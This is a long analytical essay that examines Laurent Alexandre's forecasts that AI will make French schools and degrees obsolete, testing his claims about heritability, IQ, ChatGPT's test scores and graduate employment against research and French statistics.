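# Laurent Alexandre's warnings that AI will make schools and teachers obsolete

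## Why Laurent Alexandre called the school obsolete in 2017

Laurent Alexandre, born in 1960, is a French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist who has argued since 2017 that artificial intelligence (AI) will make the school obsolete in its present form. He holds degrees from Sciences Po, the business school HEC and the École nationale d'administration, which trained France's senior civil servants. He co-founded the health website Doctissimo and became president of DNAVision, a company that sequences human genomes, according to Aspen France, a discussion institute. His medical specialty matters a little because much of his case against the school is about brains and genes, but accounts of it differ. Aspen France lists both neurobiology and urology. A senator introduced him at a parliamentary hearing in January 2017 as a neurological surgeon, but the report that printed the hearing lists him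 in its contents as a urologist, under an interview from November 2016.

The school system Alexandre attacks is state-run and centralised. The ministry, the Éducation nationale, sets a single national curriculum, recruits teachers by competitive examination and pays them. It divides the country into *académies*, each under a *recteur* appointed by the government. Towns, départements and regions look after the buildings but have little say in what children learn. Schools in the most disadvantaged areas are classed as REP+ and receive extra resources.

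### From cheap intelligence to a powerless school

Alexandre published *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences") in September 2017. The publisher's summary, in the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense's record of the book, contrasts the thirty years it takes to train an engineer or a radiologist with the few hours it takes to train an AI. The comparison rests on an argument about prices that Alexandre had already made in Parliament on 19 January 2017, at a public hearing on AI recorded in the annexes to de Ganay and Gillot (2017), *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*. He told the hearing that AI will cost next to nothing compared with human intelligence. When a good becomes free, its substitutes lose their market, and its complements, the things people use together with it, become more valuable. He counted unskilled work among the substitutes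 for AI and skilled work among the complements.

The economics here is standard. The sorting of jobs is much less secure, and Alexandre himself did not stick to it. Later in the same speech he forecast that AI would overtake the best radiologists before 2030, and he said that software without a robot body can replace very highly qualified people. The book takes this second view. Its seventh chapter, which has also appeared in Arabic as Alexandre (2024), *التحول المفصلي الأول للمدرسة* ("The first metamorphosis of the school"), sorts jobs by how much manual work and how much thought they involve. It predicts that accountants and office staff will be replaced first, followed by radiologists and software developers by about 2030, while cleaners and park keepers will keep their jobs for perhaps twenty years because robots are expensive. The safest people, in his view, are both intelligent and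 skilled with their hands. His example is the chef Alain Passard, who he says has the IQ of a student at the elite École polytechnique. He also thought it pointless to teach every child to code, because cheap AI would soon write the simple programs and a pupil of ordinary ability would do far better to learn how to read, summarise and criticise a text.

People therefore need to be complementary to AI, because a long education alone does not protect them. Alexandre proposed measuring this with a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence", or QCIA. Luc Picard (2018), reviewing *La Guerre des Intelligences*, presents the QCIA as something desirable to move towards, but nobody could use it to compare two pupils without first building a test and norms. For most of the argument Alexandre relies on IQ, a test score that ranks a person against a human population. The mean is 100 and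 the standard deviation is usually 15, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115. In Picard's account, the book warns that the minimum IQ a person needs to stay competitive with AI may rise considerably from the 2030s. It also describes a possible split into two humanities, with a welfare benefit for those left behind by other people's very high IQs.

The forecast that an IQ of 110 will no longer be enough in 2035 has a problem regardless of how fast AI improves. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. To support the forecast, one would need to know which tasks AI will still be unable to do and how well IQ predicts success at them. IQ also does not measure Passard's manual skill, which Alexandre presents as half of what makes him safe.

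At the January hearing he had put the threat more starkly, saying that by 2050, "100%" of people who are not complementary to AI will be unemployed or in subsidised work. This is close to true by definition, since "complementary" more or less means "still worth paying". Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired the government's advisory council on employment, objected to his certainty. She said the speed at which a technology spreads depends on profit and on social and ethical choices as well as on engineering, and that supermarkets had known for years how to automate their checkouts but had not finished doing so. Alexandre replied that he had called the future unpredictable and had no certainties, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast of "100%".

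He spoke about schools only briefly that day. He said French schools were "extrêmement en retard" (extremely behind), unlike those in Singapore, Vietnam or Korea, and that France should gradually renovate both schooling and vocational training. He wanted education to make workers complementary to AI whatever their level of qualification, which makes sense as a demand only if education can do that. He mentioned heredity only in a passage on personalised medicine.

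Eight months later, Alexandre was also arguing that genes leave school little influence over intelligence. Picard quotes his book as saying that school is an obsolete technology because "tout se passe avant la naissance" (everything happens before birth). According to Alexandre, DNA determines at least half of our intelligence, and family and school account for the rest. In the chapter on schools, he adds that all the billions in the world could not make up for inborn inequalities, at least not yet, and he criticizes the teaching unions for seeing every improvement in terms of more resources.

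In the same chapter, Alexandre makes an older complaint about teaching methods, which doesn't depend on genes influencing intelligence. He argues that operating theatres changed almost completely between 1900 and 2020, while classrooms only replaced blackboards with whiteboards. A teacher with thirty pupils has to teach to the middle of the ability range and loses both the quickest and the slowest. Private tutoring works better, but no country could afford a tutor for every child, and Alexandre expected adaptive software to solve that problem. He predicted that AI would first call into question most of the jobs schools prepare children for and, soon afterwards, make schools' way of passing on knowledge obsolete too.

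In 2017 Alexandre still saw a role for teachers. He thought that children's motivation depends heavily on a teacher's charisma, and he wanted the organisers of TEDx talks to train young teachers. Classrooms might close, in his view, between 20 and 70 years later, and until then he proposed tailoring teaching to each child's brain and DNA. He also asked for randomised trials of teaching methods, like those doctors run on drugs. This request is sensible but odd given his belief that everything happens before birth, because if that were true, no method could be much better than another.

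### What heritability measures

Alexandre gave his firmest figures on the inheritance of intelligence in a 2023 article in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire. He wrote that DNA determines more than 50% of our intelligence and that 64% of our differences in reading ability are genetic, which leaves about a third of those differences to family, school, effort and chance. He credits these results to several teams, including that of Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London. He concludes that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had the causes backwards. In his view, middle-class children read well because they inherited good genes, and the books on their parents' shelves have little effect.

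Figures of this kind are estimates of heritability. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences between them. If V stands for variance (the square of the standard deviation), then

heritability = V(genetic) / V(total).

Both quantities describe variation within a population, not its average level. Neither applies to a single person, so a heritability of 50% does not mean that half of one child's intelligence comes from DNA.

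Suppose a population of children has a mean IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The total variance is 15 × 15 = 225, and if heritability is 50%, genetic differences account for 112.5 of it. Now every child receives an extra year of school, which raises every score by exactly 3 points, measured on the old norms. The mean rises to 103, but each child is exactly as far from it as before, so the total variance is still 225 and the genetic part is still 112.5. Heritability, the figure that Alexandre cites, is therefore still 50%, even though the extra year raised every child's score.

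The gap between the two children is still 30 points after the extra year. Schooling that helps everyone equally does not narrow the gap, so Alexandre could be right on that narrower point. To narrow it, a school system has to give more to the children at the bottom, or give them something that works better for them. But his own forecast about jobs concerns a minimum, and whether a child reaches a minimum depends on that child's own score. If the minimum were 100, half of the children would reach it before the extra year and about 58% after it.

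The school's share of the differences between children is also likely to look small in a country like France, where all children follow one curriculum for roughly the same number of years. Because their schooling varies little, it can explain little of why they differ. If every child had exactly the same schooling, school would account for none of the differences in reading, even though most of the children would have learned to read because of it. The genetic share is not fixed either. According to *Genes and Gini* (Selita and Kovas, 2018), research has found that genetic differences explain "a greater or smaller proportion" of the variation in life outcomes.

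Alexandre's own book contains some of the best evidence against "everything happens before birth." According to Picard, the book claims that the average French IQ fell by 4 points between 1990 and 2009, that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by 8 points, and that latrines, by reducing the infections that harm children's brains, would raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling. Whether or not each figure is right, a population's genes hardly change in nineteen years, and in comparing latrines with schooling, Alexandre assumes that schooling raises IQ.

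The geneticists Alexandre relies on also drew a different lesson. He quotes a study of British examination results at sixteen whose researchers recommended improving schools by recognising the importance of genetics and letting children shape their own education around their aptitudes, an approach close to personalised learning. Alexandre also quotes Franck Ramus of the École normale supérieure as saying that the most socially disadvantaged people are, on average, also the most genetically disadvantaged. This average association doesn't show how much a good teacher can do about either disadvantage. Researchers can accept that social position is partly genetic and still treat it as something society makes, as Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues do in the title of *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*.

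### What a year of school adds

Children with higher IQ scores tend to stay in education longer, so a correlation between schooling and IQ cannot show whether schooling raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled studies that used one of three designs to address this problem. Across 142 effect sizes from 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people, they found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of education. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, quote the estimate for each design.

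| Design | Comparison | Datasets | People | IQ points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-age cutoff | Children born just before and just after the date that decides when they start school | 20 | 107,204 | 5.23 |
| Policy change | People who left school before and after a reform lengthened compulsory schooling | 12 | 456,963 | 2.06 |
| Control for earlier IQ | People with more and less education, after adjusting for an earlier test score | 10 | 51,645 | 1.20 |

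A Norwegian reform shows how the policy-change design works. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Young men of similar age therefore had to stay at school longer in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to their ability. The army tested nearly all of them at about nineteen. Researchers analysed more than 100,000 of these men and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of school, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*

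The three estimates are not equally reliable. The cutoff studies tested children aged about ten, and 38 of their 86 results come from tests of reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly, so some of the 5-point gain may come from remembering lessons. The lowest estimate adjusts for a childhood IQ test, but that test is an imperfect measure of ability at the start of university, so the adjustment removes only part of the head start of those who go. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this, and for a coarse adult test, in one large British dataset, the gain from a year of higher education fell to 0.4 points. This seriously weakens claims that university raises IQ, but it does not affect the studies of compulsory schooling, whose designs the same paper describes as strong.

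The policy-change figure of about 2 points is probably the safest one for Alexandre's question. The people in those studies were on average 48 years old when they took the test, so the gain lasted well into adulthood. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses gene variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural lottery and finds a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations per year, or about 2.4 IQ points, though the method assumes that those variants affect intelligence only through schooling. Multiplying 2 points by ten years of school would be wrong, because the reforms added years at the end, for teenagers who had already had most of their education. It is also still unclear whether another year changes the brain or "just" makes students better at taking tests, a question raised in the release on the meta-analysis that Medical Xpress (2018) carried.

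None of these studies shows that school narrows the gap between weak and strong pupils, and Alexandre cites a French case on this point. In September 2017, the month his book came out, the new education minister, Jean-Michel Blanquer, began to halve first-year primary classes in REP+ schools to about twelve six-year-olds each. Alexandre's book had named Blanquer as the reformer who might open up the system. In the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre reports that pupils in the halved classes gained 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics over a comparison group. The share of REP+ pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40% to 37% in French and from 40% to 34% in mathematics. He concedes that there was an effect but calls it very weak for an enormous cost, and treats it as proof that no educational technology can reduce intellectual inequality by much.

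The gains are small. An improvement of 0.13 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the middle of the class to about 55th place in a hundred, counting from the bottom, and by Alexandre's figures more than a third of the children in the halved classes were still in very great difficulty. But the comparison group also went to school, in ordinary classes with the same curriculum, so the figures measure what smaller classes added to normal schooling rather than the effect of school itself. The gain also compares reasonably well with the 1 to 5 IQ points, or 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations, attributed to a whole additional year of school, though the tests were different. Since the extra teachers went only to the poorest areas, the gain also narrowed the gap a little, which Alexandre's inheritance argument gives no reason to expect. A trial of the kind he asked for in 2017 could test whether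 the ministry would have achieved more by spending the same money on tutoring or better teaching methods.

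## How his reform plan changed after ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

Two years after the book, Alexandre set out a larger plan that included trials of teaching methods. His article "IA et éducation" appeared in *L'intelligence artificielle* (2019), an issue of the French law and politics journal Pouvoirs, and later in Arabic as Alexandre (2024), *IA and Education*. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Alexandre reworked the article for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, in the version that contains his figures on heredity and halved classes. Many passages are nearly the same in the 2019 and 2023 articles, so it is easy to see what he changed after ChatGPT's release.

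In both, he writes that there are two schools, the traditional one for biological brains and another for AI. He again compares the thirty years it takes to train a radiologist with the few hours it takes to train an AI. He calls ordinary schooling an archaic craft, as backward as medicine in 1750, and AI training the most powerful industry. In 2019 he added that the world has about five million schools, which make little use of their own experience, and only about ten schools for AI, whose developers earn millions.

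The comparison of training times is too favourable to AI. A few hours might be enough for a narrow program that reads one kind of scan, but companies take months to train a large model like those behind ChatGPT, and the radiologist's thirty years include early childhood. A better argument for his side is that a company can start a second copy of a trained model the same day, while training another radiologist takes years.

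Alexandre's long-term remedy is also the same in both articles. He expects the school of 2050 to manage brains instead of knowledge, using NBIC, his shorthand for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Specialists would first fit teaching to each child's neural and genetic characteristics. They would then turn to neuro-enhancement, raising mental ability by selecting and editing embryos and by stimulating the brain electronically.

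He went this far because he thought that teaching could not narrow the gaps in ability between children. In an interview with Bloëdt (2018), *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, he said that no technology could raise people's cognitive abilities, least of all those of the less gifted, and that the welfare state can redistribute money but not IQ points. He also complained that research on breast cancer alone must have received about $100 billion since 1960, and research on teaching very little. But if research on teaching has received so little, teaching's failure so far to narrow the gaps is weak evidence about what it could achieve.

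### The reforms he proposed in 2019

In 2019 Alexandre partly accepted this. He called for a worldwide effort to find better teaching methods, on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on genetic diseases and cancer. He also had fairly concrete ideas about what the Éducation nationale should do.

His model was NASA, which in his account realised that it could not do everything itself and became an incubator for innovative space companies. He wanted the ministry to do the same for hundreds of education companies, built around inventive teachers who still work in classrooms. He also wanted it to recruit entrepreneurial outsiders with the nerves to withstand bureaucracy, and to give staff on the ground complete autonomy. Otherwise, he warned, the Éducation nationale would decline as the steel industry had, because the digital giants could use cheap devices that record brain activity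 to work out how best to teach each child. He wanted many companies because he thought the brain and education interact in too many ways for there to be a miracle method.

Schools would meanwhile work like teaching hospitals, which treat patients, train doctors and do research in the same place. They would run trials of teaching techniques, and statistical evidence would replace what he calls the ideology of educationalists. He criticized politicians who promised a tablet for every pupil because he thought they were avoiding the harder work of finding out how children learn.

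The ministry could have started on these proposals the following year, without brain implants or a forecast about 2050. But the proposals conflict with each other. If a trial shows that one way of teaching fractions works better, a teacher with complete autonomy could ignore the result. Hospitals handle the same problem with guidelines that doctors may depart from when they have a reason, but Alexandre does not explain whether teachers would have to follow the evidence. Someone would also need to monitor the companies, because a founder who sells a method has an interest in how its trial turns out.

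### The unions and brain science

Alexandre wrote that the teachers' unions strongly opposed Minister Blanquer's use of brain science to improve and personalise teaching. He thought their conservatism might look archaic but their fears were understandable. Doctors had gone through the same anguish when science showed that remedies they trusted were useless or dangerous, and he wanted them to help teachers get over it. He wrote that medical intuition kills and that teachers' intuition damages pupils' brains.

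The dispute began in November 2017, when Blanquer announced a scientific council for education, to be headed by Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive psychologist at the Collège de France who studies how the brain learns to read. Within days, the main union of primary teachers, SNUipp-FSU, launched an appeal with the support of about sixty education researchers, as Libération reported in *Education : Blanquer trop fan des neurosciences ?* (2017). In the appeal, *L'école a besoin de toute la recherche*, the signatories asked the ministry to develop research in every field that concerns schools and to spread it through teacher training. They objected to the dominance of one discipline, not to research itself, so Alexandre's comparison with doctors who clung to bad remedies is somewhat unfair.

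Blanquer had himself written that neuroscience should not become a new dogma, and the council was broader than the union had feared. The historian Claude Lelièvre pointed out that two thirds of its 21 members came from other disciplines, in a blog post quoted in Acteurs publics' *Jean-Michel Blanquer joue son credo scientifique* (2018). The ministry's brochure, *Conseil scientifique de l'Éducation nationale* (2018), lists a computer scientist and the head of a social science department among the members. But the union, SNUipp-FSU (2018), remained unhappy, complaining two days after the council's installation in January 2018 that in-service training for teachers had almost disappeared. That is a problem for Alexandre's plan too, because trial results do little good if teachers never get the time to learn about them.

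Jean-François Clair and Thomas Brissaire argued in *Neurosciences et d'intelligence artificielle*, an undated paper from the secondary teachers' union SNES-FSU, that brain science and AI would both take decisions away from teachers and pupils and give them to a third party. The pupil would become an object whose "rouages" (cogs) science understands, and the teacher would carry out methods that other people had chosen. They accepted that algorithms might have interesting uses, for instance in designing digital courses. But they worried that schools would feed algorithms data about teachers and pupils, and that an algorithm would one day decide which teaching method should replace another. Like Alexandre, they compared teaching with medicine, but they drew a different lesson, that evidence-based medicine goes wrong when it leaves out the relationship between doctor and patient.

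The union also objected to the research itself. In its magazine article *Enseigner quels apports de la recherche*, SNES-FSU mocked the dream of standard pupils from standard families, studying in standard conditions with standard teachers. A randomised trial deals with part of this objection, because random assignment spreads different kinds of pupils fairly evenly across the groups. But a method that works in one set of schools may not work in another, so a ministry would need to repeat its trials in different places.

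The unions' caution about brain science has held up well. In June 2025 a deputy and a senator reviewed the subject for the French parliament's science office. They concluded that the value of neuroscience in schools was proving hard to demonstrate and that teachers were avoiding the training modules about it (Saint-Martin and Lassarade, 2025, *Les neurosciences dans l'éducation*). The field's best-known contribution concerns reading. Brain scans suggest that children who learn to recognise whole words use the right hemisphere, while those who learn by syllables use an area on the left that expert readers rely on. But the review also describes Dehaene's case of a girl who lost that left-hand area to surgery at the age of four and still learned to read almost normally with the right side of her brain, only some tens of milliseconds more slowly. Knowing which area is active is therefore not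 enough for a teacher to decide what to do.

According to Saint-Martin and Lassarade, Dehaene's council now prefers randomised trials in classrooms, which compare the results of pupils taught by different methods. This approach is roughly what Alexandre proposed with his teaching hospital, but it doesn't use brain scans.

### What he changed in 2023

By 2023, Alexandre had dropped the teaching hospitals from his plan but kept the neuroscience. His article that year does not mention an incubator, education companies, trials or unions. In 2019 he had wanted neuroscience specialists to join the schools and expected the teacher of 2050 to be a kind of cultivator of brains. In 2023 he wrote that "les docteurs en neurosciences vont remplacer les éducateurs" (doctors of neuroscience will replace educators). An educational engineer and a doctor would adapt each pupil's teaching to the child's neurons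 and any enhancement they had received.

He also dropped a reassurance about work. In 2019 he had argued that work would not die, and he blamed the fear that it would on a lack of imagination. People at the end of the nineteenth century worried about coachmen, blacksmiths and the 29,000 water carriers of Paris, he wrote, and nobody could imagine future geneticists, airline pilots or smartphone makers. His reassurance was about the total amount of work and did not extend to every worker. In the same article he quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who doubted that taxi and lorry drivers could retrain as data analysts.

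Four years later he wrote that "our marginalisation is absolutely inevitable". He expected AI to merge with robotics and the cost of robots to fall sharply, so cleaners and park keepers would also lose the protection he had promised them in 2017. He called universal income a nightmare that would sideline workers outclassed by ChatGPT from the day they left school until they entered a care home. Still, he did not predict the end of work, and he repeated that the children in the halved REP+ classes would still be on the labour market in 2070.

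His view of the danger changed because he came to expect AI to advance faster. In 2019 he had written that a severe social crisis would follow if "strong" AI, which he defined as AI with its own consciousness, were close. Fortunately, he wrote, it was not, and he cited expert estimates of its arrival that ranged from 2029 to 2199. In 2023 he expected a social crisis as soon as OpenAI released GPT-5, the next major version of the model behind ChatGPT. He expected an ethical crisis to follow when neuro-enhancement became necessary, and finally an existential crisis when AI challenged what it means to be human. He accused the French government of total denial because its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had called ChatGPT an approximate parrot.

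Meanwhile, Alexandre delayed his remedy, in which education becomes a "branch of medicine", from 2035 in the Pouvoirs abstract to 2040 in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire. A child who started school at six in 2023 would be 23 by then, so the new plan offers almost nothing to the pupils who would live through the crisis, whereas the 2019 reforms might have reached them.

### Where the IQ of 155 came from

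As evidence of urgency, Alexandre wrote in the 2023 article that in April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people, and that ChatGPT's IQ was rising by 3 points a month. He gave no source for either number, but the 155 matches the result of a test that Roivainen (2023) described in *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, an opinion article that Scientific American published on 28 March 2023.

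Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, tested ChatGPT with the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most common IQ test. The test has six verbal and five nonverbal parts. He copied the questions from five verbal parts into ChatGPT: vocabulary, similarities between things, general knowledge, everyday comprehension and arithmetic. He left out the remaining verbal part, a test of memory for digits, and all the nonverbal ones, which require eyes, ears or hands. ChatGPT reached the maximum score on similarities and general knowledge, and its estimated verbal IQ was 155.

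Roivainen called his subject "ChatGPT" throughout and never named the model. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 earlier that month (BGR, 2023), but only paying subscribers could choose it in ChatGPT, and the free version still ran on GPT-3.5. The only dated answer in his article is from 21 March, when both models were available. Alexandre may well be right that the score belongs to GPT-4, but Roivainen's article does not establish it. The score was also based on American norms, from a sample of 2,450 people, and not on French ones.

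Alexandre left out Roivainen's more sceptical conclusion. On 21 March, Roivainen had asked ChatGPT for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The answer is Sebastian, but ChatGPT replied that it did not have enough context to know which Sebastian he meant. A very high score alongside such failures suggested to Roivainen that IQ tests miss some aspects of intelligence.

A chatbot's test score is hard to interpret even if it answers every question correctly. People who are good at defining words also tend to be good at puzzles and at remembering digits, so a psychologist can use a few tests to estimate a person's other abilities. A language model need not have the same pattern of strengths, so a correct answer to one kind of question doesn't predict its performance on other kinds as it would for a person. Warne (2025), in *ChatGPT's IQ*, argues that giving ChatGPT an IQ is a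 misunderstanding because it predicts words instead of reasoning. This objection is less convincing, since a correct answer is useful however the machine arrived at it.

Alexandre's rate of increase has a further problem, which a short calculation brings out. From April 2023 to December 2026 is 44 months. At 3 points a month, ChatGPT's IQ would now be

155 + 44 × 3 = 287.

A score of 287 is about 12.5 standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one person in 10³⁴ would reach it, so no human norm can define it. IQ scores follow a bell curve, on which roughly one person in 8,000 scores 155 or more, so a sample of 2,450 people would probably contain nobody at that level. The cleverest of the eight billion people alive would score about 195, and at Alexandre's rate ChatGPT would have passed that person in May 2024.

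Alexandre nevertheless wrote that by 2050 schools would have to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT, which by his own figures would mean an IQ above 1,100. He later raised his estimate of how fast ChatGPT's IQ was rising. The description of *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast about a dinner debate in January 2025, mentions a gain of one IQ point every 4.5 days, or nearly 7 a month.

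AI has improved very fast since 2023, and there are better ways to measure it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Unlike IQ, this measure is still meaningful when a machine outperforms every human. Most of the tasks involve software, so the results do not show how well a model would teach six-year-olds, but they are much stronger evidence than Alexandre's own numbers for his view that AI is improving fast.

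### GPT-5 and the expected crisis

Alexandre also expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 within eighteen months. His article mentions events from late July 2023, so even if he wrote it at the end of that year, the eighteen months ended in mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, slightly after that deadline, and GPT-6 in 2026, at least half a year after it.

His forecast of a social crisis is harder to check, because he specified no unemployment rate, occupation or country. He most likely meant a visible shock soon after the release of GPT-5, and if so he was wrong. A slower loss of jobs would not make the forecast correct, because he had tied the crisis to the release itself.

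## The 2025 book against degrees, and how prepared French education is

In October 2025, Alexandre published *Ne faites plus d'études : Apprendre autrement à l'ère de l'IA* ("Stop studying: Learning differently in the age of AI") with Olivier Babeau, an economist who teaches at the University of Bordeaux and heads a think tank, the Institut Sapiens. Alexandre had earlier addressed the state, with plans for schools that aimed to raise children's intelligence. The new book is mostly about universities and advises young people to learn elsewhere.

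### Why the authors think a degree no longer pays

In his economic argument, Alexandre applies to graduates what he said about prices in 2017. Employers paid well for a degree because few people had the knowledge behind it, and AI now offers much of that knowledge to anyone for almost nothing. In *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, de Pape introduces an interview with Alexandre for the Belgian site 21News and calls the result the end of the "rente du diplôme", the income that a diploma used to guarantee.

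The other argument is that knowledge dates too fast for long courses. *A Wake-Up Call* (2025), an unsigned Trends News Hub blog post about the book, reports the authors' view that the useful life of professional knowledge has shrunk from thirty years to two. The post is a weak source for the exact number, though de Pape also reports the general claim. Taken literally, it would mean that what a student learned in the first three years of a five-year master's was already out of date by graduation. That may be true of a programming tool but is hardly true of algebra, and the authors seem to agree, since the post says they recommend a solid grounding in mathematics and computer science. Short courses have the same problem. What a student learns in six weeks on the current AI tools will probably date faster than anything else they could study, although a six-week course is easier to repeat.

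Alexandre told de Pape that if he were 18 he would start a company immediately. He also recommends self-teaching, very short courses and a "maîtrise chorégraphique" (choreographic command) of AI systems, which presumably means directing several of them at once. According to the blog, the authors expect AI to require longer hours and more effort, and they value skills that machines copy badly, such as speaking in public, caring for people and building a network.

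### Whether the title is meant literally

Babeau defended the book in a filmed debate with teachers of *classes préparatoires*. These intensive, usually two-year courses prepare students for the entrance examinations of the *grandes écoles*, France's selective schools of engineering and business. Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles ?* is a machine-made summary of the debate. It misspells names and often leaves the speaker unclear, so it is useful only for the broad positions.

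In that summary, Babeau says the book supports lifelong learning, because today's students will still be working in 2060 or 2070. He credits his own preparatory class with making him curious and rigorous. Someone in the debate suggested that the title implicitly invites readers to attend such a class. The blog post also makes an exception for major research and theses, for which it says universities remain essential because they impose the necessary discipline.

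So Babeau, at least, does not mean the title literally. Alexandre's remark about starting a company at 18 is closer to the literal meaning. Both seem to advise against long, undemanding degrees, and their main target is the ordinary university course. This advice is easier to defend than the title but much less new, since ambitious French families have long preferred preparatory classes to universities.

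The teachers still objected. Olivier Sarfati, who founded a private preparatory school, argued that preparatory classes develop the skills people need in the age of AI. One speaker rejected the book's claim that the winners now come from Twitch and TikTok instead of Sciences Po or HEC, pointing to the many entrepreneurs who went through preparatory classes. The teachers' best argument was that only a few people can teach themselves without guidance, and that most students aged 18 to 20 need deadlines, marks and someone to push them. Students who teach themselves also go without the charismatic teachers Alexandre wanted in 2017.

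*(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative ?*, an essay on the website of a Swiss upper secondary school, argues that Alexandre can call ChatGPT the best teacher he has had only because his own schooling taught him to check and compare what it tells him. He could still be right about today's students, but because he has degrees himself, his own career is not evidence for his advice.

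### What French degrees are worth

The newest French figures come from *Obtenir son diplôme améliore les chances d'accéder aux postes les plus qualifiés*, which Insee, the national statistics office, released in June 2026. Insee followed children who entered secondary school in 2007 and looked at their jobs in 2023, when nearly all were 26 or 27. The table covers those who had finished their studies and obtained the highest diploma they tried for. A *cadre* is a manager or senior professional, and "intermediate" jobs include technician and nurse.

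| Diploma | In work | Average net monthly pay | *Cadre* | *Cadre* or intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering or business school | 92% | €2,610 | 81% | 95% |
| Master's (five years) | 90% | €2,240 | 56% | 90% |
| *Licence* (three years) | 89% | €1,970 | 7% | 74% |
| Two-year higher diploma | 88% | €1,820 | 4% | 50% |
| General or technological baccalauréat | 77% | €1,670 | 3% | 31% |
| Vocational baccalauréat | 87% | €1,700 | 1% | 20% |
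| CAP (basic vocational certificate) | 83% | €1,690 | 1% | 12% |

Someone with a master's earned €570 a month (about 34%) more than someone who stopped at the general baccalauréat. Some of that gap would exist without the degree, because students who reach a master's had better results to begin with. But they had worked for fewer years by age 26, so the gap may well grow.

One of Insee's findings does support Alexandre. The researchers compared people who finished their diploma with people who reached the final year but left without it, adjusting for earlier results and family background. Finishing added only 3% to pay on average, and for master's, *licence* and two-year students it made no significant difference to the chance of having a job. But the people who left had studied for nearly as long, so the comparison doesn't support skipping the course. Finishing a master's also raised the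 chance of a *cadre* job by 15 percentage points.

The book's point about scarcity is also partly right. In 2024, 53% of people aged 25 to 34 in France had a higher education degree, against 44% in the European Union, according to Insee. A graduate quoted by Bozonnet (2024), in *Le déclassement des diplômés de master*, complained that so many people now take long courses that they all end up stuck. A common degree distinguishes its holder less, but not having one is a bigger handicap where most young people do, so an 18-year-old cannot conclude that it is safe to go without. Despite such complaints, Martinez (2026), in *Le sentiment d'être sur-diplômé chez les jeunes*, found that long studies mostly lead to jobs in the field studied and to higher positions.

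The short routes are riskier than they look in the table. Sanchez (2026) points out in *Et si la voie professionnelle était la solution aux problèmes d'emploi* that about 500,000 young people in France are very far from the labour market, and that two thirds of them came through vocational education. Insee's figures suggest that leaving without a diploma is one reason. Among those who reached the last year of a vocational baccalauréat and left without it, only 74% had a job. Finishing raised the chance of having a job by 9 points, more than for any other diploma. Starting a company is not an obvious alternative, since Insee describes self-employment among young people as fairly marginal and most common in the health and liberal professions, which often require advanced degrees.

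All of these people were in their jobs by 2023, so the figures can't show what AI agents have done to graduates' prospects since. *Les jeunes diplômés s'adaptent à la nouvelle donne du marché du travail* (Brillet, 2026) describes weaker recruitment and graduates who worry about AI, but the French economy was also slowing, which would reduce hiring even without AI. American payroll data are more informative. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

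This is good evidence for Alexandre's warning that AI threatens skilled beginners, but much weaker evidence for his advice. Software developers are among the most exposed workers, and a self-taught programmer of twenty would be competing with graduates for the same junior jobs, but without a degree. The advantage of the older workers also suggests that experience is worth more than before, which would be a reason to combine study with work. French students can do this through apprenticeships, but the state has been cutting them back. Gatineau (2026), the president of CY Cergy Paris Université, regrets this because apprenticeships had allowed students from modest backgrounds to take ambitious courses while earning a wage.

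### Whether universities admitted the wrong students

Alexandre told de Pape that universities were in trouble before AI arrived. He said they had thought they could take in every young person, and had accepted some who were not clever enough and others who were not hard-working ("courageux"). He added that today's world is not made for lazy people.

Part of this is a common view in France. Thierry Coulhon, who advised President Macron on higher education and now heads the Institut polytechnique de Paris, told Marianne in *Tout le monde critique Parcoursup* (2026) that it is not reasonable to send a whole age group to university. He wants students to enter only courses where they have a chance of succeeding, especially vocational ones. But he blames the institutions for the shortage of such courses, which are expensive, complicated to set up and unpopular with academics, who find lecturing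 more rewarding.

Insee's data also suggest that failure depends on more than ability and effort. Students with weak results at about 15 do tend to fail more often later. But students whose parents have few or no qualifications fail more often in the final year than the children of graduates, and the researchers also name family problems, disability and illness as possible causes. A university that admitted fewer people would turn away many students who could have succeeded with better support.

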